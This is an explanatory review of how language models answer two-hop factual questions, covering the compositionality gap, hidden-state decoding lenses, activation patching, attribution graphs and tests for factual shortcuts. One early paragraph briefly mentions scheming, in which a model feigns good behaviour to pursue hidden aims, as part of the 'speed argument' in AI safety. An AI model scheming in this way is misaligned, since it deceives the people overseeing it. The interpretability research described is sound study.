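# Factual shortcuts in language models: answering two-hop questions without the intermediate entity

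## Two-hop questions and how a language model recalls a fact

A two-hop question is one whose answer follows from two facts that share an entity the question does not name. An example, written as a sentence to complete, is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The unnamed entity is John Lennon, who performed the song Imagine and married Yoko Ono, so the answer is Yoko Ono. A person would normally work out Lennon first. A large language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues, can often give the right name immediately, without writing out any intermediate steps. We cannot tell from its output alone whether the network internally represented Lennon.

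Researchers study these shortcuts partly to learn how models store knowledge. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, point out that a model that combines facts when needed does not have to store every conclusion separately. If it has memorised the conclusions instead, correcting a basic fact in its weights will leave them uncorrected. The findings also bear on the speed argument in AI safety. Its proponents hold that training disfavours scheming, in which a model feigns good behaviour to pursue hidden aims, because the extra reasoning takes computation. A general tendency toward shortcuts would seem to support them.

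The Imagine example comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), whose dataset contains 82,020 two-hop prompts built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The paper represents each fact as a triplet of entity, relation and entity, so the example joins (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) to (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). The general form joins (e1, r1, e2) to (e2, r2, e3), where e1 is the source entity, e2 the bridge entity and e3 the answer entity. The first hop leads from Imagine to Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Ono.

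Yang and colleagues treat each relation as a function, so the whole question becomes e3 = r2(r1(e1)), or the spouse of (the performer of (Imagine)). Because a function returns one value, they keep only facts with a single answer or a clearly best-known one. Lennon had an earlier wife, Cynthia Powell, so this example uses the best-known answer. "The spouse of John Lennon is" has the same correct answer but needs only one fact, so it is a one-hop prompt.

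### What a transformer does with a prompt

Practically all the models in these studies are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then rewrites the vectors. The vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. Leaving out some normalisation steps, layer ℓ updates the hidden state x of token i by adding two things to it:

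$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The term a is the output of the attention sublayer, the only part of the network that moves information from one token to another. The sublayer consists of attention heads, each of which assigns weights only to the current token and the ones before it, and adds a weighted mixture of their transformed hidden states. The term m is the output of the feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Many researchers think of MLPs as a memory in which a pattern in the incoming vector triggers the writing of associated content.

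One run through all the model's layers is called a forward pass. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the prompt's final token into a probability for every possible next token. In the Imagine prompt, attention must therefore move any information about the song that affects the prediction to the final token, "is", by the last layer.

### Recalling one fact

The usual account of single-fact recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is Apple. They then disabled parts of the computation to see which ones the answer depended on.

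Geva and colleagues found that the early layers enrich the last token of the subject. In "Beats Music is owned by", that token is "Music", and the MLPs add information associated with the company to its hidden state. They could read such hidden states as ranked lists of words; the list for Iron Man included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. In the upper layers, nearly half of the fifty top-ranked words occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the MLPs in ten consecutive early layers cut that share by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30 percent.

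Meanwhile, the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt. In the middle and upper layers, attention then carries the fitting attribute, Apple, from the subject's last token to the end of the prompt. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the subject in those layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the relation's words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, with the effect occurring in earlier layers. Attention seems to actually select the attribute, since the right one ranked on average only about 1,000th in the subject's own list before attention picked it out.

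This account of fact recall is incomplete, since at least one attention sublayer in GPT-2 produced the eventual answer as its top word in only 68.2 percent of prompts.

Later work has kept the outline but changed much of the detail. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked mainly at the model Pythia-2.8b and found no single lookup. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads promote things connected with the Colosseum (Italy, Rome) whatever the question, others promote countries in general (Italy, Spain), and Italy scores highest because both groups promote it. Some heads promote attributes that don't help answer the question. For example, one still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan comes from. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still describe enrichment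 and extraction as the canonical account, but add that the contributions of several mechanisms add up to the answer.

The parts of the network that enrich the representation also seem to vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and Llama models, but found that the earliest attention sublayers contribute more in Qwen models. Their evidence is somewhat mixed, because restoring those sublayers in a corrupted run repaired recall, but severing them barely hurt it. They needed a blunter intervention that blanked whole stretches of a module's output to settle the question.

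Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, got a rather different result in a larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B, where single MLP neurons appear to act as access points to everything the model has stored about one entity. For 99 percent of 200 well-known entities, the best candidate neuron was in the first six of 28 layers. In 131 of the 200 cases, suppressing that neuron eliminated recall about its entity while leaving recall about other entities intact. Activating the right neuron at a meaningless placeholder "X" put the correct answer among the model's top five guesses for 63.3 percent of 109 test questions, compared with 1.8 percent for a neuron that belonged to another entity. The effects were weaker in the six other models they tried. These neurons are hard to reconcile fully with what Choe and colleagues report, though their featured Qwen model is much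 smaller and the tests differ. The two studies agree that the relevant processing at the subject's token happens early.

The last steps of recall happen in later layers. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) swapped hidden states between prompts in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. In early layers, replacing the hidden state at the entity's token, such as France's with Japan's, changed the answer in 90 to 100 percent of cases, while the same swap at the last token changed it in only about 2.4 percent. The last-token swap took effect only in much later layers. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the last token's hidden state began to determine the relation around layer 10 and the entity around layer 20. Across the four models, it began to determine the entity between about three fifths and nine tenths of the way through the layers.

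### Two recalls in one pass

A two-hop prompt seems to require this procedure twice. Biran and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the network uses the same machinery for extracting knowledge both times, first to get from Imagine to Lennon and then from Lennon to Ono. The word order in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" helps with the first hop. Both relations come before the song's title, so the hidden state at "Imagine" can already reflect that the first hop requires a performer, which makes that token the natural place for Lennon to appear.

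Recalling a fact is harder in the second hop than in a one-hop prompt. When the prompt is "The spouse of John Lennon is", Lennon's name enters at the bottom of the stack and passes through every layer that might hold facts about him. In the two-hop prompt, no token carries his name. If a representation of Lennon forms, it forms partway up the stack, and only the layers above it can use it. Each layer has its own weights and runs once per pass, so a model may hold the fact about Lennon's marriage in its early layers and complete the one-hop prompt, yet be unable to reach that fact in the two-hop prompt. If entities in general have access points as early as the ones Yona and colleagues found, the difficulty could be severe. Agarwal leaves open whether his staging applies to prompts with several hops.

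Lack of depth is probably a smaller problem for two-hop questions than it sounds. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate how many elementary operations a network can perform one after another before it must produce a token. For a transformer with L layers, vectors of width D and a text of T tokens, this serial depth grows as L(log T + log D). Their upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest, though these bounds are little guide to how much of the depth a trained model uses. Still, the models in *Hopping Too Late* have between 32 and 80 layers, which seems like enough for two recalls. The order of the layers is a more awkward constraint, because the second fact has to be available in layers after the one where the model retrieves the first.

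### The compositionality gap

The subject took shape in 2022, when Ofir Press and colleagues published *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They put two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts to OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models, and compared the results with the models' answers to the two single-hop questions. The models kept missing combinations of facts that they got right one at a time. The compositionality gap is the size of that shortfall:

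$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{both single facts right, two-hop answer wrong}}{\text{both single facts right}}$$

In this literature, a model "knows" a fact if it answers the single-hop question correctly. The denominator excludes questions that depend on facts the model doesn't know, because a wrong answer from a model that never learned who performed "Imagine" doesn't show a failure to combine facts.

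The gap persists in models newer than GPT-3. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it on four tasks, two of them factual (the birth year of a book's author and the capital of a park's country) and two not. It fell from 72 percent in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 percent in the largest, but did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion parameters. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also describes scale alone as insufficient. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the failures vary by domain and setting, so any single figure is a poor summary.

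The gap also measures only outputs, a weakness that matters more than the exact percentage. A model that has memorised a direct link from Imagine to Yoko Ono scores the same on this question as a model that works through Lennon. A shrinking gap can therefore mean that models compose facts better or that they have memorised more conclusions.

### Writing the bridge entity down

Everything so far concerns latent reasoning, in which the model computes the answer without writing intermediate steps. In chain of thought, the model writes the steps out. It might produce "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" and then continue with "The spouse of John Lennon is". Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to its next forward pass, so the bridge entity, John Lennon, now goes through the early layers like any other name, and the second hop becomes a one-hop prompt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues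 explain that in a standard transformer, a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only through the written text. Experimental designs that feed a final hidden state back in as the next input would make this distinction less clear, because Lennon could then return to the early layers without the model writing his name.

Writing out the reasoning helps a great deal, though it does not remove every error. Biran and colleagues recommend it to anyone who simply wants the best accuracy. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of 18 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons in text before answering, and 49 percent for GPT-4o, which does not. For DeepSeek's models, the gap was 31 percent with such reasoning and 41 percent without it. Khandelwal and Pavlick do not guess why o4-mini did so much better, since OpenAI has not published how it works.

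### Composition, shortcut and failure

Suppose a model completes both one-hop prompts correctly and must now finish "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without writing anything else first. One possibility is hop-by-hop composition, in which the model forms an internal representation of John Lennon and uses it to find Yoko Ono. If the model forms that representation but it doesn't contribute to the answer, this isn't composition.

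The model may also get the answer through a factual shortcut, a learned association that yields Yoko Ono without using the bridge entity. Texts about Imagine often mention her, so a network trained on enough of them could link the song directly to her name. Biran and colleagues describe a related possibility, in which the network treats "the spouse of the performer of" as a single relation from songs to people. A survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Opening the Black Box*, counts such direct associations as a main way in which models bypass multi-step reasoning.

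Or the model may know both facts and still give the wrong answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered 119 of 120 single-hop questions correctly, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions built from them correctly. When they were wrong, they typically gave the bridge entity, for example "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This suggests that the first hop had worked and the second had not, though twenty questions is a very small sample.

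Yang and colleagues suspect that models also combine several routes to a single answer, from simple word co-occurrence to real multi-hop reasoning, and Chughtai and colleagues' findings on single facts make this plausible. A failure is visible in the output, but composition and a shortcut both produce "Yoko Ono", so researchers have to read the hidden states or intervene on them to tell the two apart.

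## How to tell whether a model has worked out the intermediate entity

When a model completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", we could make three claims about the intermediate entity, John Lennon. The weakest is that he is decodable, meaning that some procedure applied to a hidden state returns his name. A stronger claim is that the model uses its representation of Lennon, so changing that representation changes the answer. The strongest is that the answer depends on that representation alone, because the model has no other route from the song to Ono.

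A representation of Lennon can be decodable from a model's activations even if the model never uses it. Early layers add associated information to a subject's last token, so the last token of "Imagine" probably encodes Lennon even in a prompt like "The release year of Imagine is", where he is irrelevant. Finding Lennon at that token in the two-hop prompt therefore doesn't show whether the model used him to find his wife or got Ono from a memorised link to the song.

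The model can also use Lennon without depending on him alone. Suppose Ono's score is the sum of 3 points from a route through Lennon and 2 points from a direct link with the song, while her closest rival has 1 point. (The numbers are invented, but Chughtai and colleagues found a similar adding-up for single facts.) If we delete Lennon, Ono still wins by 2 points to 1, so anyone who looks only at the top answer will wrongly conclude that the model didn't use him. If we instead replace Lennon with David Bowie, whose best-known wife is Iman, then Iman gets 3 points and beats Ono's 2. The answer changes even though the direct link still adds to Ono's score.

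### Reading a hidden state

The simplest decoder is the logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. It takes the hidden state of one token after layer ℓ and treats it as if it had already come out of the last layer:

$$\text{lens}(x^{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\right)$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector, as it does before the model's real output. The matrix W_U has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so multiplying by it gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At the last layer, these probabilities are the model's actual prediction. At an earlier layer, they are what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. Applying W_U to earlier layers makes some sense because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so W_U may still be able to decode a concept that an early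 layer added.

To look for Lennon, we would apply the lens at the token "Imagine" after each layer and see whether "John" or "Lennon" rises in the ranking. A rise is evidence only that Lennon can be decoded from the hidden state. "John" is weak evidence for Lennon in particular, since many names begin with it.

If neither word climbs, we have learned less than it seems. The logit lens assumes that every layer writes concepts in the same coordinates as the last layer, and nothing in training guarantees this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a decoder that drops the assumption, the Jacobian lens:

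$$\text{lens}_J(x^{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_{\ell}\,x^{\ell})\right)$$

Here J is a matrix that describes how a small change to a hidden state at layer ℓ changes the final hidden states of that token and later ones, averaged over a thousand ordinary prompts. Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but in earlier layers the Jacobian lens returns intelligible words while the logit lens returns noise. The Anthropic researchers still find the logit lens quite useful. They think less of the tuned lens, a variant that learns a map for each layer by matching the model's final prediction. On prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, it tends to return the output instead of that step. On the Imagine prompt, it might return Ono from a hidden state that also represented Lennon.

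The Jacobian lens can also miss information that a model has. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with a fixed line width. The model broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some record of how many characters it had written, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered 46. The model had the information in both cases, but the lens showed it only in the second. So when a model answers a two-hop question correctly and researchers find no bridge entity, the entity may still be present. A failed search is stronger evidence that the entity is absent if the same decoder regularly finds comparable entities in comparable prompts.

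Patchscopes, a technique from 2024, uses the model itself to generate a text description of a hidden state. A researcher runs the Imagine prompt and saves the hidden state of "Imagine" after some layer. She then writes a second prompt that lists a few names with a short description of each and ends in a meaningless placeholder such as "x". As the model processes this prompt, she replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one and lets the remaining layers run. If the model then generates "John Lennon, English musician", the saved state contained enough information to identify him. Biran and colleagues used this method to find the layers in which a model resolves the bridge entity.

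Patchscopes can recover names that span several tokens, which the logit lens can't, and doesn't require the hidden state to resemble an output. However, the layers that generate the description also process the vector further. If the saved vector encoded only "the performer of Imagine", those layers might complete the lookup and produce "Lennon" even though the original run had not identified him by that point. A positive result therefore shows that Lennon is recoverable from the vector with some further computation. A negative result may only mean that the researcher inserted the vector at a layer that couldn't use it, or chose a poor second prompt.

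### Changing a hidden state

The Anthropic paper has a clear example of a concept that can be decoded during a task without affecting the output. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked to name the language, the model said French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it continued in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens at about the same rate in every task. The model must still have represented the language somewhere, since it went on writing in Spanish, but the representation decoded by the lens played no part in the writing.

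A model can answer wrongly even when the bridge entity is decodable. Pan and colleagues describe work on two-hop questions in which errors arose because late-layer signals for the bridge entity outweighed those for the answer. Researchers therefore have to intervene on the model to learn whether it uses Lennon to reach its answer.

Activation patching moves a hidden state from one run into another. For example, we could run "The spouse of the performer of Space Oddity is", whose answer is Iman, and save the hidden state at the end of the song's title. We then run the same prompt with "Imagine" as the song and replace the hidden state of "Imagine" at the same layer with the saved one. If the model now answers "Iman", the hidden state at that position and layer controls the answer.

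This does not show that Bowie controls the answer. The vector carries everything the model had gathered about Space Oddity, including which song it is, so a memorised link from Space Oddity to Iman would produce the same result. A better experiment would change only the part of the vector that represents Lennon and leave everything about Imagine in place, but that requires knowing which part represents Lennon.

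A test may give a negative result because the entity sits at another token or layer, or because a second route supplies the answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* gives a sense of how common such second routes are. Ömer Tekin Yavuz gave three small models two-hop questions, one of which starts from The Lion King and leads through its main character, Simba, to the correct answer, Scar. For each question, he copied the activations of 12 MLP neurons from a run on the first-hop question (who is the main character of The Lion King?) into the run on the two-hop question. The models then began their answers with the bridge entity (Simba in this example) in 26 of 32 chains, while copying 12 random neurons never changed the preferred answer. The full group of neurons made the model prefer the bridge entity in 28 chains, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common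 were each enough to do so.

Yavuz does not claim that this is strong evidence that the neurons carry the bridge entity. When he copied in activations from an unrelated two-hop question, the correct answer still lost most of its lead over the bridge entity, so part of the effect comes from simply disrupting the model. The choice of replacement value also matters. In another experiment, on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27 percent, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions did almost nothing. Each of these neurons had nearly the same value for every question, so zeroing them removed something the model needed that had no detectable connection to the particular city.

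Attention knockout tests a path between two tokens. An attention head gives token i a score s for each token j that it can draw on, and turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Researchers knock out an attention connection by setting its score to minus infinity in a block of layers. This makes its weight zero and increases the other weights so that they still add up to one. Geva and colleagues used this method to stop the last token of a prompt from attending to the subject. In the Imagine prompt, we could cut the connection from "Imagine" to "is" in the middle layers. If Ono's probability falls sharply, the answer depends on something that passes through that connection in those layers, but this could be Lennon, the song itself, or Ono if the model has already found her. If the probability doesn't change, the information may have moved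 in other layers. In a longer phrasing, such as "The performer of Imagine has a spouse named", it could also have moved through one of the words in between.

### A test of both hops

Yang and colleagues combined a reading method with an intervention in February 2024. They used three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. Their main example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

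One test of the first hop applies the logit lens to the last token of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'" and records the log-probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name, called the entity recall score. The test then changes the description so that it no longer refers to him, and checks whether the score was higher for the original prompt, which should happen about half the time by chance. Some changes replace the song with "Thriller", and others replace the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". Changing the relation seems more informative, because the song's title stays in the prompt. If the model merely associated Stevie Wonder with the song, this change should make little difference to his score.

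The second hop is harder to test. Yang and colleagues first measured how similar the model's predictions are for the two-hop prompt and for the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Writing these two probability distributions as p₂ and p₁, and their cross-entropy as H, the consistency score is

$$\text{consistency} = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2)$$

A higher score means more similar predictions. Checking only for "Lula" would miss a model that composes the two facts but is wrong about Stevie Wonder's mother. If the model has wrongly learned that her name is Mary, it should predict "Mary" in both cases, which raises its consistency score.

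Next, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises the entity recall score fastest:

$$\hat{x}^{\ell}(\alpha) = x^{\ell} + \alpha\,\nabla_{x^{\ell}}\,\text{recall}(x^{\ell})$$

If the model uses its representation of Stevie Wonder to find his mother, strengthening that representation should bring the two predictions closer together. The test checks whether a tiny nudge of this kind raises or lowers consistency, using the sign of the derivative at α = 0. In a randomly initialised model, the nudge raised consistency half the time, as expected by chance. The results below cover all prompts, at the layer where each test succeeded most often.

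| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Only the first hop gets more reliable as the models grow. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why Press and colleagues found that the compositionality gap did not shrink with model size. For the smallest model, both tests succeeded on the same prompt in up to 46 percent of cases when Yang and colleagues changed the song and in 38 percent when they changed the relation, compared with 25 percent by chance. The relation figure rose to 43 percent in the largest model, but the song figure did not grow with size.

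The results behind these averages vary a great deal between types of question. The paper's abstract is somewhat generous in reporting strong evidence for certain relation types, with the pathway used in more than 80 percent of prompts. A type counted as strong evidence for the whole path if both hops succeeded in 64 percent of its prompts, a threshold set by multiplying 0.8 by 0.8. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 12 of the 52 types met this threshold when Yang and colleagues changed the song or other source entity, and 9 did when they changed the relation. One type, about the national anthem of a country that the prompt only describes, did reach 82 percent in the 13-billion-parameter model. The second hop alone exceeded 80 percent in ten types for the smallest model and in only five for the largest. All these figures are for the best layer, which probably inflates the results a little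 for the smaller types, since some have fewer than 50 prompts.

The study gives good evidence that the bridge entity becomes more decodable when the prompt describes it, and moderate evidence that strengthening it helps. It does not show that the models got their answers this way. The derivative gives the direction of an effect but little information about its size, and Yang and colleagues state that the pathway they looked for may not be the one that mostly determines the output. But they intervened on only one layer at a time and tested only one pathway, so they may also have missed some composition.

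### Dallas, Texas and Austin

A year later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) analyzed a single two-hop prompt in much more detail in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The source entity is Dallas and the bridge entity is Texas.

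Individual neurons are hard to interpret because they usually respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model, which replaces the MLP neurons with 30 million artificial units called features. Only a few features are active on any one input, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The replacement model copies the attention weights from the original model's run on the same prompt and adds error terms to correct the features' errors. The researchers used it to compute an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the answer. They discarded the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

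In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that push the model to name some capital city. Together, the Texas and capital features raise the probability of "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to the features for saying "Austin", without passing through Texas.

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the capital features weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features mostly unchanged.

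The swap experiment is more direct. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the model uses its representation of Texas. It is much better evidence than patching a whole hidden state would be, because the intervention changed only the features for the state. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, which Lindsey and colleagues think may be because such features fit less naturally into the circuit.

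Because there is also a direct connection from Dallas, this doesn't show that the answer depends on Texas alone. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning happens alongside shortcut reasoning in the same answer. The Sacramento result is compatible with this, just as Iman could beat Ono in the invented example while the link from Imagine to Ono remained intact. A prompt like this one can't be classified as either composition or shortcut, because the model did both and their contributions added up. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger, since an experiment on the real model supported it, while the evidence for the shortcut comes mainly from the graph.

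The Dallas example may not be typical. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample of successes. They present these cases as proof that a mechanism exists and do not estimate how often it operates. Some of the checks are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the intervention holds features fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some of the changes will match the graph. The change in the model's output is not guaranteed in this way.

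### Similar tests in 2026

*ADAG* (2026) repeated the Dallas question on an openly available model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as part of a method for labelling attribution graphs automatically, and reports the model's answers after interventions on each cluster of features. The probability of "Austin" stayed above 94 percent when several of the clusters were steered. Steering a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered it to 52.7 percent, with "Oklahoma" at 22.1 percent and "Atlanta" at 11.8 percent. Steering a cluster connected with capital cities made the model answer "Texas", the bridge entity, with a probability of 93.4 percent. We would expect this if the intervention disabled the second hop and left the first one working.

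The Anthropic paper from July 2026 includes a test on many more prompts and on larger models. One of its examples is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the Jacobian lens at intermediate layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, replacing the bridge entity with a random one from the same category. The answer changed to fit the replacement in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

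The direction for "spider" might already partly encode "8", in which case swapping spiders for ants would also change the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the bridge entity took effect about 17 percent earlier at the median, which suggests that the model represents the spider before it works out the number of legs.

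They also measured how much of the bridge entity's representation the lens captures. For 90 prompts, they built a vector for the bridge entity without using the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the same entity in different ways. They then split this vector into a part that the lens can express as words and a remainder. The expressible part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, against 28 percent for the remainder. When they also held the expressible part at its original value, so that later layers could not rebuild it, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6 percent of trials. In these prompts, the model therefore mostly uses the part of the representation that the lens can decode, unlike in the continuation of the Spanish passage.

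Some of the 30 percent of swaps that failed on Sonnet and Opus may reflect shortcuts, since a strong direct association could outweigh the swapped entity, but swaps can also fail for other reasons. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the same kind of swap on one-hop prompts such as "the capital of France is", exchanging France for China. The answer to such a prompt plainly depends on the entity it names, yet the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. The failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap. The success rates on two-hop prompts therefore can't be turned into an estimate of how often the models compose.

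## What a factual shortcut is and how to detect one

A factual shortcut is a stored link from the source entity to the answer entity, such as one from Imagine to Yoko Ono. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, made what seems to be the first systematic study of these links. They describe a shortcut as one fact whose relation is the whole chain. Instead of combining (e1, r1, e2) with (e2, r2, e3), the model has stored

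$$(e_1,\ r_1 \rightarrow r_2,\ e_3)$$

which in this case is (Imagine, spouse of the performer, Yoko Ono). The chain and the shortcut end in the same entity, so the difference only shows when a fact changes. Ju and colleagues use the question of which continent will host the next Olympic Games, at a time when the next host was Japan. A model could go from the Games to Japan and from Japan to Asia, or it could have linked the Games to Asia directly. If we change the host to France, the first model should answer Europe and the second will still answer Asia.

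A stored link doesn't have to include the relations. A model may raise Ono's score whenever a prompt contains the song's title. This would help with the spouse question, but would push the model toward the wrong answer if we asked for the performer's first wife, Cynthia Powell. A link that includes the whole chain of relations would affect only the spouse question.

### Popular answers and telling names

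Models can also reach the right answer without either composition or a stored link. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a prompt about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, ending with "the country of". The intended path goes through 1984 to the United States. But Johansson was also born in the United States, so many texts mention the two together, and a model may have linked them for reasons unrelated to the Olympics. The model may also answer "United States" because this often follows "the country of", whoever the question is about.

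Yang, Kassner and colleagues count both as shortcuts, but distinguish subject-object links from relation-object links. The popular guess uses no stored fact about Johansson and would be the same for a French actress, so it isn't a factual shortcut in Ju and colleagues' sense.

The source entity's name can also hint at the answer. If we ask for the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located, "Washington" is a strong hint. This case is harder to classify because a model can use the hint in two ways. It can infer the United States from the name and then recall the anthem, which uses the bridge entity, though the model may have learned nothing about the university. It can also go straight from "Washington" to "The Star-Spangled Banner", which is a shortcut triggered by part of the name. Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude such questions from their dataset.

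### Four tests and where they disagree

The simplest test is to delete part of the question and check whether the model still answers correctly. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", Biran and colleagues gave each model "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model produced "Yoko Ono" for either prompt, they removed the full question from that model's data. A correct answer without the song suggests that the model guessed a popular name, while a correct answer without "the performer of" suggests that it linked the song directly to Ono. The test removed 10 to 14 percent of the 82,020 questions, depending on the model. The share may well be higher among correctly answered questions, since the total includes questions that the models can't answer in any form.

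The prompt "The spouse of Imagine is" can give the wrong result in two ways. A model might treat it as clumsy English, take "Imagine" to mean the song's performer, and find Ono through Lennon, so the test would remove a question that the model had answered by composition. A model that stored "spouse of the performer" as a single relation might fail when the word "performer" is missing, and the test would miss its shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues say that Biran and colleagues overlook links between source and answer. This is a little unfair, since the prompt is meant to detect those links, but failure on one clipped prompt is weak evidence that the model has none.

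Another test is to look for correct two-hop answers from models that lack one of the two facts. If a model can't name the performer of Imagine but still names Yoko Ono as the performer's spouse, it presumably didn't use Lennon as an intermediate step. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines shortcuts this way. The inference can be wrong, because a model may have a fact and still fail on the wording of the single-hop prompt. It may also reach the right answer through the wrong intermediate entity. For example, a model that gives someone's birthplace as Lyon instead of Paris will still name France as the country where she was born. The test also can't detect shortcuts in models that have both facts, as they usually do for famous entities.

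Liu and colleagues think these answers come from an early guess at the last token, which they compare to intuition. In GPT-J, disturbing the early-layer activations of the last few tokens lowered the correct answer's probability more than disturbing those of the source entity. In the stronger Llama 3 8B, disturbing the source entity mattered more. This fits their view that weaker models rely more on direct recall. However, they tested only questions for which the models also knew each individual fact, so the experiment did not include any shortcuts as they define them.

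Knowledge editing allows a more direct test because researchers can change the bridge entity. Suppose we edit the model's weights so that the performer of Imagine is David Bowie, then ask for the spouse of the performer of Imagine. A model that composes should now answer "Iman", while a model with a shortcut should still answer "Yoko Ono". This test is the closest to the definition of a shortcut, since a shortcut ignores the bridge entity. But it works only if the edit has replaced Lennon everywhere the model might retrieve him from, and meeting that condition turns out to be a serious problem.

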